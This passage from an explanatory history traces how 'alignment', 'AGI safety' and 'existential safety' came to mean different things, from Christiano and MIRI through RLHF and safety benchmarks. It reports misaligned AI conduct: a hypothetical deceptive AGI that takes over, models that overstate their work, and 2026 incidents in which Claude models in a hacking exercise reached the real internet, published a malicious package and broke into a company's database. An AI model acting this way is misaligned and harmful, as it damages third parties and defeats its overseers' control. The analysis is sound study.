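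A participant called zhukeepa had classed every item on the list as an alignment failure. He expected a well-meaning AI to make such a mistake by default, unless it was very good at recognising which decisions were important enough to bring to its operators. Christiano thought recognising them would be fairly easy, because an AI wouldn't need much philosophy to notice that an agreement binding it forever is a serious matter, even if judging the terms would take extraordinary wisdom. Wei Dai was less sure, because Christiano's proposed methods might produce an AI that was brilliant in some areas and foolish in others.

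Checking with the operators would help more in some of these cases than in others. The binding agreement is easy to recognise, and there may be time to discuss it. But the AI that develops too slowly wouldn't know to ask about an argument it hadn't thought of.

A hostile AI kept in a box is the reverse case, because it fails Christiano's definition but can pass MIRI's. Christiano described his definition as much narrower than some others, and it does cover less research. Work on better boxes, for example, belongs to MIRI's field but not to his. As a test of a particular system, though, his definition isn't simply narrower, since each definition passes a system that the other fails. A well-meaning AI that gives in to blackmail passes Christiano's and fails MIRI's. The boxed AI passes MIRI's only if it is useful. A hostile machine that does nothing hasn't produced a good outcome, and it wouldn't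 satisfy Bensinger, who wanted AGI to accomplish something ambitious.

### "Intent alignment" and "outcome alignment"

In a 2019 talk, published with *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano called his problem "intent alignment" and presented it as one part of making AI go well. The other main parts were making AI competent and coping with its effects on the world. This breakdown included Wei Dai's neglected problems, though not under the name "alignment". The word "intent" was easy to drop in conversation. When asked on the podcast AXRP (2021) what alignment was, Christiano began with "by alignment, I mean" and then corrected himself to the slightly more specific term, intent alignment.

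People started to call the broader idea "outcome alignment", but they didn't agree on what that meant either. In one online discussion, a participant distinguished four possibilities, since an AI might merely intend something or actually achieve it, and its aim might be either what a person wants the AI to do or the person's true goals. The participant took "outcome alignment" to mean achieving the person's true goals, while another used it for achieving what the person wants the AI to do. Intending to pursue the person's true goals had no name, although the first participant thought it especially important to have one.

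Critics later objected that humanity might not survive even if every AI were intent-aligned. Another difficulty is that Christiano's definition doesn't distinguish an AI that shares its operator's values from one that works for payment, like an employee who would leave for a better offer. Both count as aligned for as long as they try to do what the operator wants.

By 2023 some people wanted to replace the word altogether. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* proposed "aimability" for making an AI do what its developer or user intends, whether that is good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best results. Bensinger replied that people should accept that "the alignment problem" was ambiguous, and he distinguished three overlapping versions of it:

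- Intent alignment means getting an AI to try to do what it thinks the user wants. In practice, he thought, researchers who used the term were mostly interested in making AI generally helpful.
- "Strawberry problem" alignment means getting an AI to carry out a few very difficult tasks safely and reliably. He named it after MIRI's example of the two identical strawberries. The tasks he had in mind would end the period in which somebody else's AI might destroy the world.
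- CEV-style alignment means getting an AI to work out fully how to make the future good. The initials stand for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's old proposal.

Outcome alignment is split between the last two. A machine that made the strawberries perfectly would solve one version of the problem, even if it had no information about what makes a life good.

One reader objected that an AI built to end a period of danger by performing a few tasks sounded like a superintelligent weapon. Bensinger answered that he had in mind something less forceful, such as using AI to speed up the emulation of human brains on computers. In any case, he no longer thought alignment was tractable enough for humanity to rely on such a plan and wanted international agreements to halt the dangerous technology instead.

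He also reported that Yudkowsky worried about letting "alignment" mean only that an AI obeys a particular person. This definition would usefully make it clear that the same techniques could serve bad purposes. But idealistic young researchers might conclude from it that alignment was for sober people making AI useful to the powerful, and that anyone who wanted AI to be good for the world should go elsewhere.

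## 2018–2023: "AGI safety" and "existential safety" as alternatives

While Christiano and MIRI disagreed about what "alignment" meant, some of their colleagues used other names for the field. "AGI safety" is named for the kind of machine that might do harm, and "existential safety" for the harm itself. The difference matters most when someone uses a perfectly obedient machine to cause terrible harm.

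### Safety for one kind of machine

In 2018 Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter published a review of the literature on what they called AGI safety. It covered the safety problems people had identified for AGI and attempts to solve them, as well as forecasts of when AGI would arrive and public policy on it.

The name "AGI safety" suited DeepMind, which had set out from the beginning to build AGI. In 2025 Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, and many of his colleagues described the company's approach to "technical AGI safety and security". They divided the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrated on the first two. In this scheme, alignment is only part of AGI safety.

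Steven Byrnes, a physicist who took up AGI safety research, wrote in *Branding* that he preferred that name because engineers, politicians and military leaders already understand and approve of safety engineering, whereas people who hear "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means. He also wanted a term that included work on confining AI in boxes, on AI with limited tasks or limited effects, and on strategy and forecasting. He wanted to reserve "alignment" for value alignment, which isn't exactly what this work is about.

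He wasn't sure that "value alignment" was right either, because an AGI's goals should refer to human values without copying them. People value love, for example, but they would want an AGI to help them fall in love, not to fall in love itself.

Readers questioned whether "safety" was so popular. One said a friend had visited Washington and found that military leaders distinctly disliked the word. Another suggested that they might react like gun owners who take talk of gun safety as a call to ban guns, when the speaker only means that people should handle them carefully. Byrnes had been thinking of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which has run programmes called Safe Genes and Safe Documents. All of this is weak, anecdotal evidence.

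People who agreed on the name "AGI safety" could still disagree about whether it covered deliberate misuse. Byrnes later excluded it. If somebody wants to kill everyone and uses an AGI to do it, he counts that as a success for AGI safety, because the machine did what its user intended. He compared this to "nuclear weapons safety", which doesn't include preventing a deliberate, authorised launch. He thought misuse was a real problem, but he put it under a broader heading, such as avoiding existential risk from AGI. DeepMind's 2025 paper did include misuse, though its title had "security" in it as well as "safety".

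### Why "existential"?

When Critch and Krueger published *ARCHES* in 2020, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They listed MIRI's agendas and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as related work, so their complaint was about what those documents left out.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) added "existential" to "safety" because, it argued, the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten humanity's survival. Researchers could therefore make all of those systems safe and still learn little about how to prevent extinction. The paper treated finding out which methods would carry over to far more powerful systems as a research problem in itself.

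They also restricted the subject to human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, and what would count as extinction is fairly clear. By contrast, a researcher who wants to build AI that provably benefits humanity, as Russell does, has to say what benefits humanity, and people disagree about that.

They avoided making their argument depend on AGI or superintelligence, because a machine might not need to be better than people at everything to be deadly. Instead they introduced the term "prepotent AI". An AI system is prepotent if it meets two conditions:

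- Deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry.
- No group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try.

A system might become prepotent by doing better research and engineering than all the world's experts together, by copying itself and using up resources too fast for anyone to intervene, or by persuading nations to hand over control. A prepotent AI could be rather stupid in most respects, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal as a side effect of copying itself. The virus only has to defeat the immune system.

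Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "misaligned" only if people couldn't survive it. This gives the word another meaning, which depends neither on what the AI is trying to do nor on whether the results are good in general.

Critch and Krueger thought that a prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless people took care to make it safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and complicated food, while machines can operate under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth, taken far enough, would remove something people need. This is a good reason to worry about a prepotent AI picked at random, but developers don't pick their designs at random. They accepted that the danger depends on how much care people take, and did not try to estimate how much would be enough. They also asked why anyone should take the risk when people could build very useful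 AI that isn't prepotent.

### More than one person and more than one AI

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as people delegating tasks to machines. This description avoids assuming that the machine has a point of view. People have to understand what the system will do, tell it what they want, and be able to regain control if either of these fails.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) classifies delegation by the number of people or institutions and then the number of AI systems. In "single/single" delegation, one person relies on one system, as with Christiano's operator H and AI A. In "multi/multi" delegation, many people rely on many systems. Most existing research under names like "AI safety" and "AGI safety" was about the single/single case.

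ARCHES argues that the single/single case, in which one person delegates to one AI system, is unlikely to last long. Once this works well with a powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it. They can also make money by selling copies, and competitors will try to build their own. Soon there will be many owners and many systems, even if the original research considered only one of each.

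A new kind of failure then becomes possible, for which no one group is solely responsible. Suppose Group A runs a powerful system for managing machine-learning projects online, and the system lacks one important ability it would need to be prepotent. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. Group A's system finds and uses the algorithm, and becomes prepotent. Each group might have checked its own work and found nothing alarming.

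Critch and Krueger also asked readers to imagine that in ten years half of all humans could think a thousand times faster. These people would presumably be perfectly aligned with themselves. Science and diplomacy might advance wonderfully. But people might wreck the environment before agreeing on rules if the fastest-growing industries were the polluting ones, or new opportunities to seize power might lead to war. A sudden supply of obedient AI systems could have similar effects.

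A more hopeful view is that people will solve these problems through ordinary politics once they have reliable machines. In 1987, countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As counterexamples, Critch and Krueger cited the First World War, in which generals had not yet worked out how to fight with machine guns and poison gas, and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They didn't predict which precedent AI would follow, but argued that researchers should prepare technical methods for the multi/multi case before anyone needed them.

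### A low mark for alignment

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), published on the Alignment Forum in November 2020, defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". This definition is closer to Bostrom's idea than the one in *ARCHES*, because a permanent tyranny might qualify even if nobody died. Critch used "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, from car crashes to superintelligence, and "AI alignment" to mean getting an AI to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants.

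Critch said that people on the forum where he was writing often treated these terms as near-synonyms, which he thought was a mistake. About half of his motivation for the post was concern that alignment research would not be enough for existential safety, because it usually considered one person and one AI.

He then rated ten research areas by how much new work in them would help, and called the scores entirely subjective. Learning people's preferences and making systems robust to unfamiliar conditions each got 1 out of 10. Avoiding side effects got 4, fairness got 6, and computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's wishes into a decision, got 7. Accountability got 8, as did interpretability, which tries to make an AI's reasoning understandable to people.

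Many readers of the forum would have expected the reverse of these scores, because preference learning was a central topic in alignment research and they would have thought of fairness as a different field. Critch gave a 3 to "agent foundations", the theory of how agents make decisions, and estimated that about half of the world's progress in it came from MIRI. But he thought it was the best area on his list for learning to think about existential risk, and gave it an 8 for educational value.

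He used a calculation to explain why scale matters. Suppose people let AI systems perform an operation a million times, and any one of them could cause a disaster. If each is independently safe with probability *p*, the chance that all are safe is *p*<sup>1,000,000</sup>. For even a 55% chance of avoiding disaster, *p* must be about 99.99994%. A method that works the first thousand times in a laboratory is not nearly good enough, particularly if the world changes as people use it.

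Critch rated fairness and accountability highly because of what he called "governance demands", such as a public demand that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. Companies can resist a demand by calling it technically impossible, but this excuse is less convincing if researchers have already published a way to meet it. Fairness researchers were answering a demand that already existed, and he thought they helped to establish that governments can make demands of AI at all.

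Daniel Filan, another researcher on the forum, objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless. For example, an established company can influence a regulator so that the rules mainly keep out its competitors. He hoped researchers would help meet only the demands that deserved it. But he also thought that most people value survival, so giving more people a say over AI companies would probably make extinction less likely.

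### Christiano's reply

Critch argued that progress in alignment was generally unhelpful to existential safety because it would speed up the use of powerful AI and leave less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano answered with what he called a standard argument for alignment. AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if the systems were much more competent than people. This is less likely if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do. Christiano couldn't tell which step Critch rejected.

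Their clearest disagreement was about robustness. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better research on reliability would bring the release forward without making the released product more reliable. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

Suppose a company will release a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. The system now scores 4 on each, and its speed improves by a point every year, so the company will release it in two years with a reliability of 4. If researchers raise its reliability to 5, the company will release it in one year with a reliability of 5. The research makes the system safer but also brings its release forward by a year, and whether that is better overall depends on what people would have done with the extra year.

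Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. This seems too strong for the software industry, which has always sold products with known faults. It is more plausible for aircraft or medical equipment.

Christiano also doubted that many of the remaining problems needed computer scientists. He thought firms and governments could use aligned AI much as they use employees now, and systems representing different people could deal with one another in markets or democracies. He considered improving those institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, but expected most of the work to look unlike AI research.

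Critch answered that giving everybody a more powerful servant doesn't automatically make society healthier. He wanted AI systems to fit into society, meaning that outsiders can see what the systems are doing and that it is fair. If people can't see this, they may fight over it. He thought the most likely source of existential catastrophe was problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Christiano suspected that they disagreed because they had different estimates of how large the various risks were, and neither offered much evidence that would change the other's estimates.

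### More alignment, more demand

In 2023 Krueger complained that people still used "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" interchangeably. He distinguished three meanings of "alignment": getting AI systems to do what we want, getting them to *try* to do what we want, and a community of people trying to prevent human extinction. He wanted to keep only the second, which is Christiano's intent alignment. He thought that most AI research aims to get AI to do what we want, and that calling the community "alignment" suggests that intent alignment is the only way to prevent extinction.

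Other ways include laws and agreements between countries, as well as technical work that isn't alignment, such as assurance (finding out whether a system is safe), which he returned to in 2026. He also wrote that if everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter, the world might end by noon, so even perfect intent alignment might not save anyone.

He argues that solving intent alignment completely might make people much safer, but a moderate improvement might mainly increase the demand for AI. Suppose 100 companies each run a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a year. If researchers reduce the risk from each system by a tenth, and the safer product attracts another 50 companies, the expected number rises to 150 × 0.0009, or 0.135. Demand has to grow by only about 11% to cancel out the improvement.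 If the researchers had reduced the risk by 99%, demand would have had to grow a hundredfold.

Krueger's argument is strongest for improvements that customers notice. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, a method that Christiano had helped to develop, and an assistant that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that doesn't. But if researchers removed a hidden tendency to deceive from a system that already behaved well in every test, customers would see no difference and would have little reason to buy more of it. The argument therefore counts more against teaching AI to be helpful than against work on deception.

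The objection to increasing demand for AI also applies to research that Krueger and Critch favoured. Customers might buy more AI if someone could assure them that it was safe. Critch expected companies to use interpretability to speed up product development, and still gave it 8 out of 10. Anyone who opposed all research that increases demand would have to give up much safety research as well as alignment.

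Whether demand grows enough to outweigh the benefits is an empirical question, and Krueger offered no figures. His distinction between the terms doesn't require any, because "alignment" and "existential safety" cannot mean the same thing if a gain in alignment could even possibly make extinction more likely.

One participant in the discussion said that listeners easily shorten Krueger's preferred name, "AI existential safety", to "AI safety", which they may think is about self-driving cars. Another thought that people would dilute any term for catastrophic risk until the idea became mainstream. Krueger used "existential safety" for both a problem and the community that works on it, and thought nobody could yet say clearly which technical research counted as existential safety.

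### Safe but useless

Critch and Krueger thought the word "safety" was too broad. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI objected instead that safety was too low a goal, because a developer can make an AI safe by making it useless.

He pointed out that people already knew how to build AI that doesn't destroy the world, but not how to build AI that is also powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else's AI might destroy it. He also disliked the suggestion that safety means never taking a risk. He wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually, because he thought much of the future's value depended on it.

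His own standard for "safe" was much looser than the one used in engineering. Following Yudkowsky, he called an AGI safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't consider those odds acceptable, but he thought that a team able to get the risk of a really useful AGI down to 50% would have solved most of the problem and could easily reduce the risk much further.

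He compared this to a randomised circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Over 10,000 independent runs, the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. The comparison is only loose. A reader asked whether two such AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with small random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both killing more than a billion people. If the 50% reflects ignorance about whether the design works, rather than random variation between runs, both will probably succeed or fail together, and repetition doesn't help.

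The most forceful reply in the discussion defended "safety" as a public name. Its author argued that everyone who works on AI wants good outcomes, so listeners would take a name about good outcomes to mean whatever they already believed. The author thought "alignment" was no better, because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. "Safety" at least starts from the idea that AI systems can cause unintended harm, which, in the author's view, makes the risk of extinction easy to explain. The reply added that researchers would keep making AI more capable whether or not the name encouraged them.

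Another participant found it hard to think of cases where safety would conflict with a good future. One was permanent surveillance to prevent anyone from building advanced AI, and someone else added economic stagnation. People with very different moral views can agree to prevent a catastrophe, and they may then have time to argue about what a good future is.

Someone also proposed "AGI x-safety", to make clear that both the machines and the danger are extreme. Someone else replied that "existential" makes people think only of extinction and "safety" leaves out the good things AI might do, but still preferred "existential safety" to plain "safety". Soares preferred "alignment", though he said its meaning was shifting and he might need a new word soon.

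### Grading companies on existential safety

"Existential safety" is now one of six areas in which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. Russell and Krueger were among the seven experts on the panel. In the latest edition, published in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. It was the industry's weakest area. In December 2025 it had been among the worst, with companies getting only Ds and Fs, according to Fortune (2025).

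The grade covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of AI used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy and scored higher mainly because of their own research and their support for outside research. The index treats existential safety as one part of AI safety, as Critch did, but its category is narrower than his. A company's promises to pause development and its position on new laws count towards other grades, although either could affect whether humanity survives.

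One reviewer thought companies should not rely on alignment as their main safety strategy. The worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, were arguably cases of alignment "working 'too well'", in which a chatbot agreed with or helped a user when it should have disagreed or refused.

### Six cases

The table shows whether each case is the kind of failure each name refers to. "AGI safety" is used in Byrnes's sense, "outcome alignment" in MIRI's, and "existential safety" in the sense of Critch's 2020 post.

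| Case | AI safety | AGI safety | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian in fog | Yes | No, it isn't AGI | No, it was trying to avoid her | No, the system isn't advanced enough | No |
| A hiring model marks down women | Disputed, since many people call this ethics | No, it isn't AGI | Depends on whether the company wanted fair hiring | No, the system isn't advanced enough | No |
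| A well-meaning AGI tries to repair the climate and makes the Earth uninhabitable | Yes | Yes | No, it was trying to help | Yes | Yes |
| A deceptive AGI behaves well until nobody can stop it, then takes over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hostile AGI does useful work in a box that it can't escape | No, while the box holds | No, while the box holds | Yes | No, while the box holds | No, while the box holds |
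| An obedient AGI helps its owner seize power permanently | Yes, unless "safety" covers only accidents | No, this is misuse | No, it does what its owner wants | Disputed, since the owner is happy with the result | Yes |

Only the deceptive system fails on every count, which may be why it is such a common example. People who use different names can discuss it at length without noticing that they are working on different problems, but they would notice much sooner if they discussed the owner who seizes power. Even "existential safety" includes that case only under its later definition, because in *ARCHES* a dictator who kept everyone alive would not have counted.

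## 2021–2026: Companies and governments give both words new meanings

For most of the 2010s, people needed a thought experiment or a toy program to show an AI that could do a task but wasn't trying to. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a commercial language model that behaved this way.

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet. If you gave it a list of fruits in English and French, ending with "Apple" and an arrow, it would probably add "Pomme". But it didn't follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with several more story assignments. That was a reasonable prediction, since one writing assignment often follows another on a web page. To get the answer they wanted, users had to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with it.

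Few customers wanted to do this. The companies needed to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and they called the work "alignment".

### Helpful, honest and harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) called an AI "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The co-authors included Amodei and Olah, who had helped widen the meaning of "AI safety" in 2016.

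Their definition is broad. When an honest assistant claims to be 80% confident, it should be right 80% of the time. A harmless one should refuse to help build a bomb. It should also avoid being offensive or discriminatory, so the definition includes a good part of AI ethics. They acknowledged that the three aims can conflict, and that people who deploy an AI have to take responsibility for how they define alignment.

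Askell and colleagues argued that anyone who can study a problem directly needs a good excuse not to. Earlier alignment researchers had one, because no capable general-purpose AI existed. Askell and colleagues shared the concern that extremely capable systems would pose a different kind of problem, but they thought the best preparation was to align existing models first and watch what happened as models grew. Repeated failure would at least show where the difficulties were and give people a strong reason for caution.

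The simplest method the researchers tried was to put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of the user's question. In these conversations, an assistant behaved well. With this text, large models did better on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and lost little or none of their ability to write code. Small models often got worse at such tasks. The researchers called the ability a model loses in exchange for better behaviour an "alignment tax".

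### InstructGPT

OpenAI used a more thorough method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and retrained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the "reward model", learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B score *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.
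3. The main model practised on about 31,000 prompts, and the training adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

Researchers call the last two steps reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and Schulman were among the paper's authors.

The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

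InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text, but it was no less biased. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but was much more toxic when they asked it to be toxic. One would expect this from a system that has become better at doing what its user wants.

InstructGPT could also be too compliant in smaller ways. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and gave theories that it attributed to "some experts".

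Ouyang and colleagues said that they had aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed those contractors, and made no claim about human values in general.

### Did "alignment" lose its meaning?

After InstructGPT, someone could work on alignment full-time without having any opinion about human extinction. Some people on LessWrong objected to this use of the word. One argued that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions simply made it more capable, and that OpenAI shouldn't call this alignment.

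Christiano replied that it depends on what the model already understands. He would call it capability research to teach a model to understand an instruction, and alignment to train it to follow one it already understands. The InstructGPT results suggest that much of the work was alignment in this sense. French and computer code made up a tiny part of the contractors' data, yet the retrained model wrote the story about the frog and could answer questions about code. It had evidently learned most of what it needed before the contractors started.

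He also denied that the companies had taken the word from anybody. He said "alignment" had never meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone, since Russell's definition and MIRI's were both broader from the start. The person he was arguing with conceded this but pointed out that when people on LessWrong discussed alignment, they had usually been talking about existential risk.

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), David Krueger recalled that most AI researchers had once thought it silly to talk about what an AI system wants. GPT-3 made the problem practical, and questions that he and his colleagues had worried about for years became central to the field almost overnight. But he thought that in the process researchers had begun to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want, while the original problem was getting an AI to *want* to do it.

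GPT-3 was also an easy case, because anyone could see that it had ignored the request for a story. MIRI worried about a harder case, a system that behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, though they valued being able to see quickly what worked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, includes the concern that these techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface". Researchers at both companies knew the limits of their work, but people who haven't read the papers can't learn those limits from the word "aligned".

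### "Notkilleveryoneism" and "superalignment"

Some people who worried about extinction responded with a name that referred explicitly to preventing it. By March 2023, a post on MIRI's website referred to a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the older word in brackets as an explanation.

The name was partly a joke, but people could understand it without knowing any philosophy. Steven Byrnes defended it on similar grounds in *Response to nostalgebraist*, where he argued that the appeal of not killing everyone doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

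One reader objected that people shouldn't talk about killing "literally everyone" unless they are confident that a misaligned AI would do that, since it might take control and leave many people alive. Byrnes accepted the point and said he didn't use the term himself. Taken literally, the term also leaves out permanent tyranny, which Bostrom counted as an existential risk. Christiano found the term amusing and sympathised with the people who wanted it, but he usually just said he wanted to find out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us.

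OpenAI already used "alignment" for its work on chatbots, so in July 2023 it announced a separate team for "superalignment". In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" MIRI's 2014 agenda had used "aligned" without a prefix for smarter-than-human systems.

InstructGPT's method works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI expected the method to fail for systems much more intelligent than their supervisors. The company planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with enormous amounts of computing power. To check their methods, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their tests caught them. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem. In a footnote, they said that solving it would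 include producing evidence that convinced other researchers it had been solved.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received close to that much. One said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the last year. The team's two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year.

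### What safety tests measure

Once companies advertised their models as safe and aligned, people wanted to know whether the tests behind these claims measured anything more than general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated this question. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

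The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then compared it with the models' results on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that the safety test and the capability score rank the models in the same order, and 0% means that the rankings are unrelated. A negative figure in the table means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

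| Intended subject of the test | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with people's preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising AI on hard tasks | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
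| Resisting tricks that make a model break its rules | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety tests, including both alignment tests, were closely tied to capability, but the main bias tests were not. If a field deserves its own name for doing work that wouldn't happen anyway, bias research has a better claim than alignment research by this measure.

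The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and its stated confidence is always 80%. The first model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But its Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, is 0.24, while the second model's is 0.10, because the formula also rewards being right. A company could therefore improve a model's score on this measure of self-knowledge just by making the model more accurate.

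Ren and colleagues concluded that current alignment tests mostly measure ability. They also called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, but their results don't support a claim that strong. One of these tests, Chatbot Arena, asks people which of two answers they like better. A high score doesn't show that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, and Christiano's definition never implied that it would. Ren and colleagues also listed flattery under "machine ethics", though many researchers would call it an alignment problem. Flattery got worse as models became more capable.

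The results also don't show that alignment training is useless. Ouyang and colleagues started from the same model each time and found that training with human feedback improved its answers, in the contractors' judgment, more than making it a hundred times larger did. Ren and colleagues knew that researchers could hold the model fixed in this way, but doubted that companies would do so once a test became popular.

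### What "aligned" covers now

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) set four aims for aligned systems: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Robustness includes coping with unfamiliar conditions, and ethicality includes avoiding bias against particular groups. The survey therefore puts both reliability research and AI ethics inside alignment, although researchers are usually said to have chosen the word to exclude them. It also has a section on international governance. Ji and colleagues said that no definition of alignment was universally accepted, and they still treated alignment as only one part of AI safety.

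Because the word is so broad, people can disagree about whether the same models are aligned. In March 2026, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable. One of his measures was how well they followed the "spec", a company's document setting out how its model should behave. He didn't think alignment was improving fast enough to match the rising stakes, and he listed dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems.

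Others were less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. By contrast, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and stop before they have finished. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, argues that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that this doesn't settle the problem for more powerful ones.

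Some of this disagreement is about what words mean. A model that falsely claims to have finished a job is misaligned in an everyday sense, but it may still be very far from wanting to take over the world.

### Recklessness

Several accidents in 2026 made the definition matter. Anthropic tests its Claude models by asking them to break into a practice computer and find hidden text. In several of these tests, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the system, so the models were able to go online and attacked real companies.

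In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic changed its mind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task even when this could do harm.

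The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers later edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from various points in the record. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

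Whether the model was misaligned under Christiano's definition depends largely on what it believed. Anthropic wanted it to solve an exercise, not to attack strangers. If the model sincerely believed the strangers weren't real, it made the same kind of mistake as the assistant who bought apples. If it was looking for an excuse to carry on, its motives are harder to defend. The evidence for Mythos 5 suggests that it was looking for an excuse, although Anthropic's attempts to examine its internal state supported this only weakly.

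Claude Opus 4.7 is a different case. It correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its behaviour looks more careless than disloyal, but Anthropic still counted the recklessness as misalignment. This use of the word is broader than Christiano's, and probably sensible for a company whose software can break into other people's computers.

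### Aligned, or apparently aligned?

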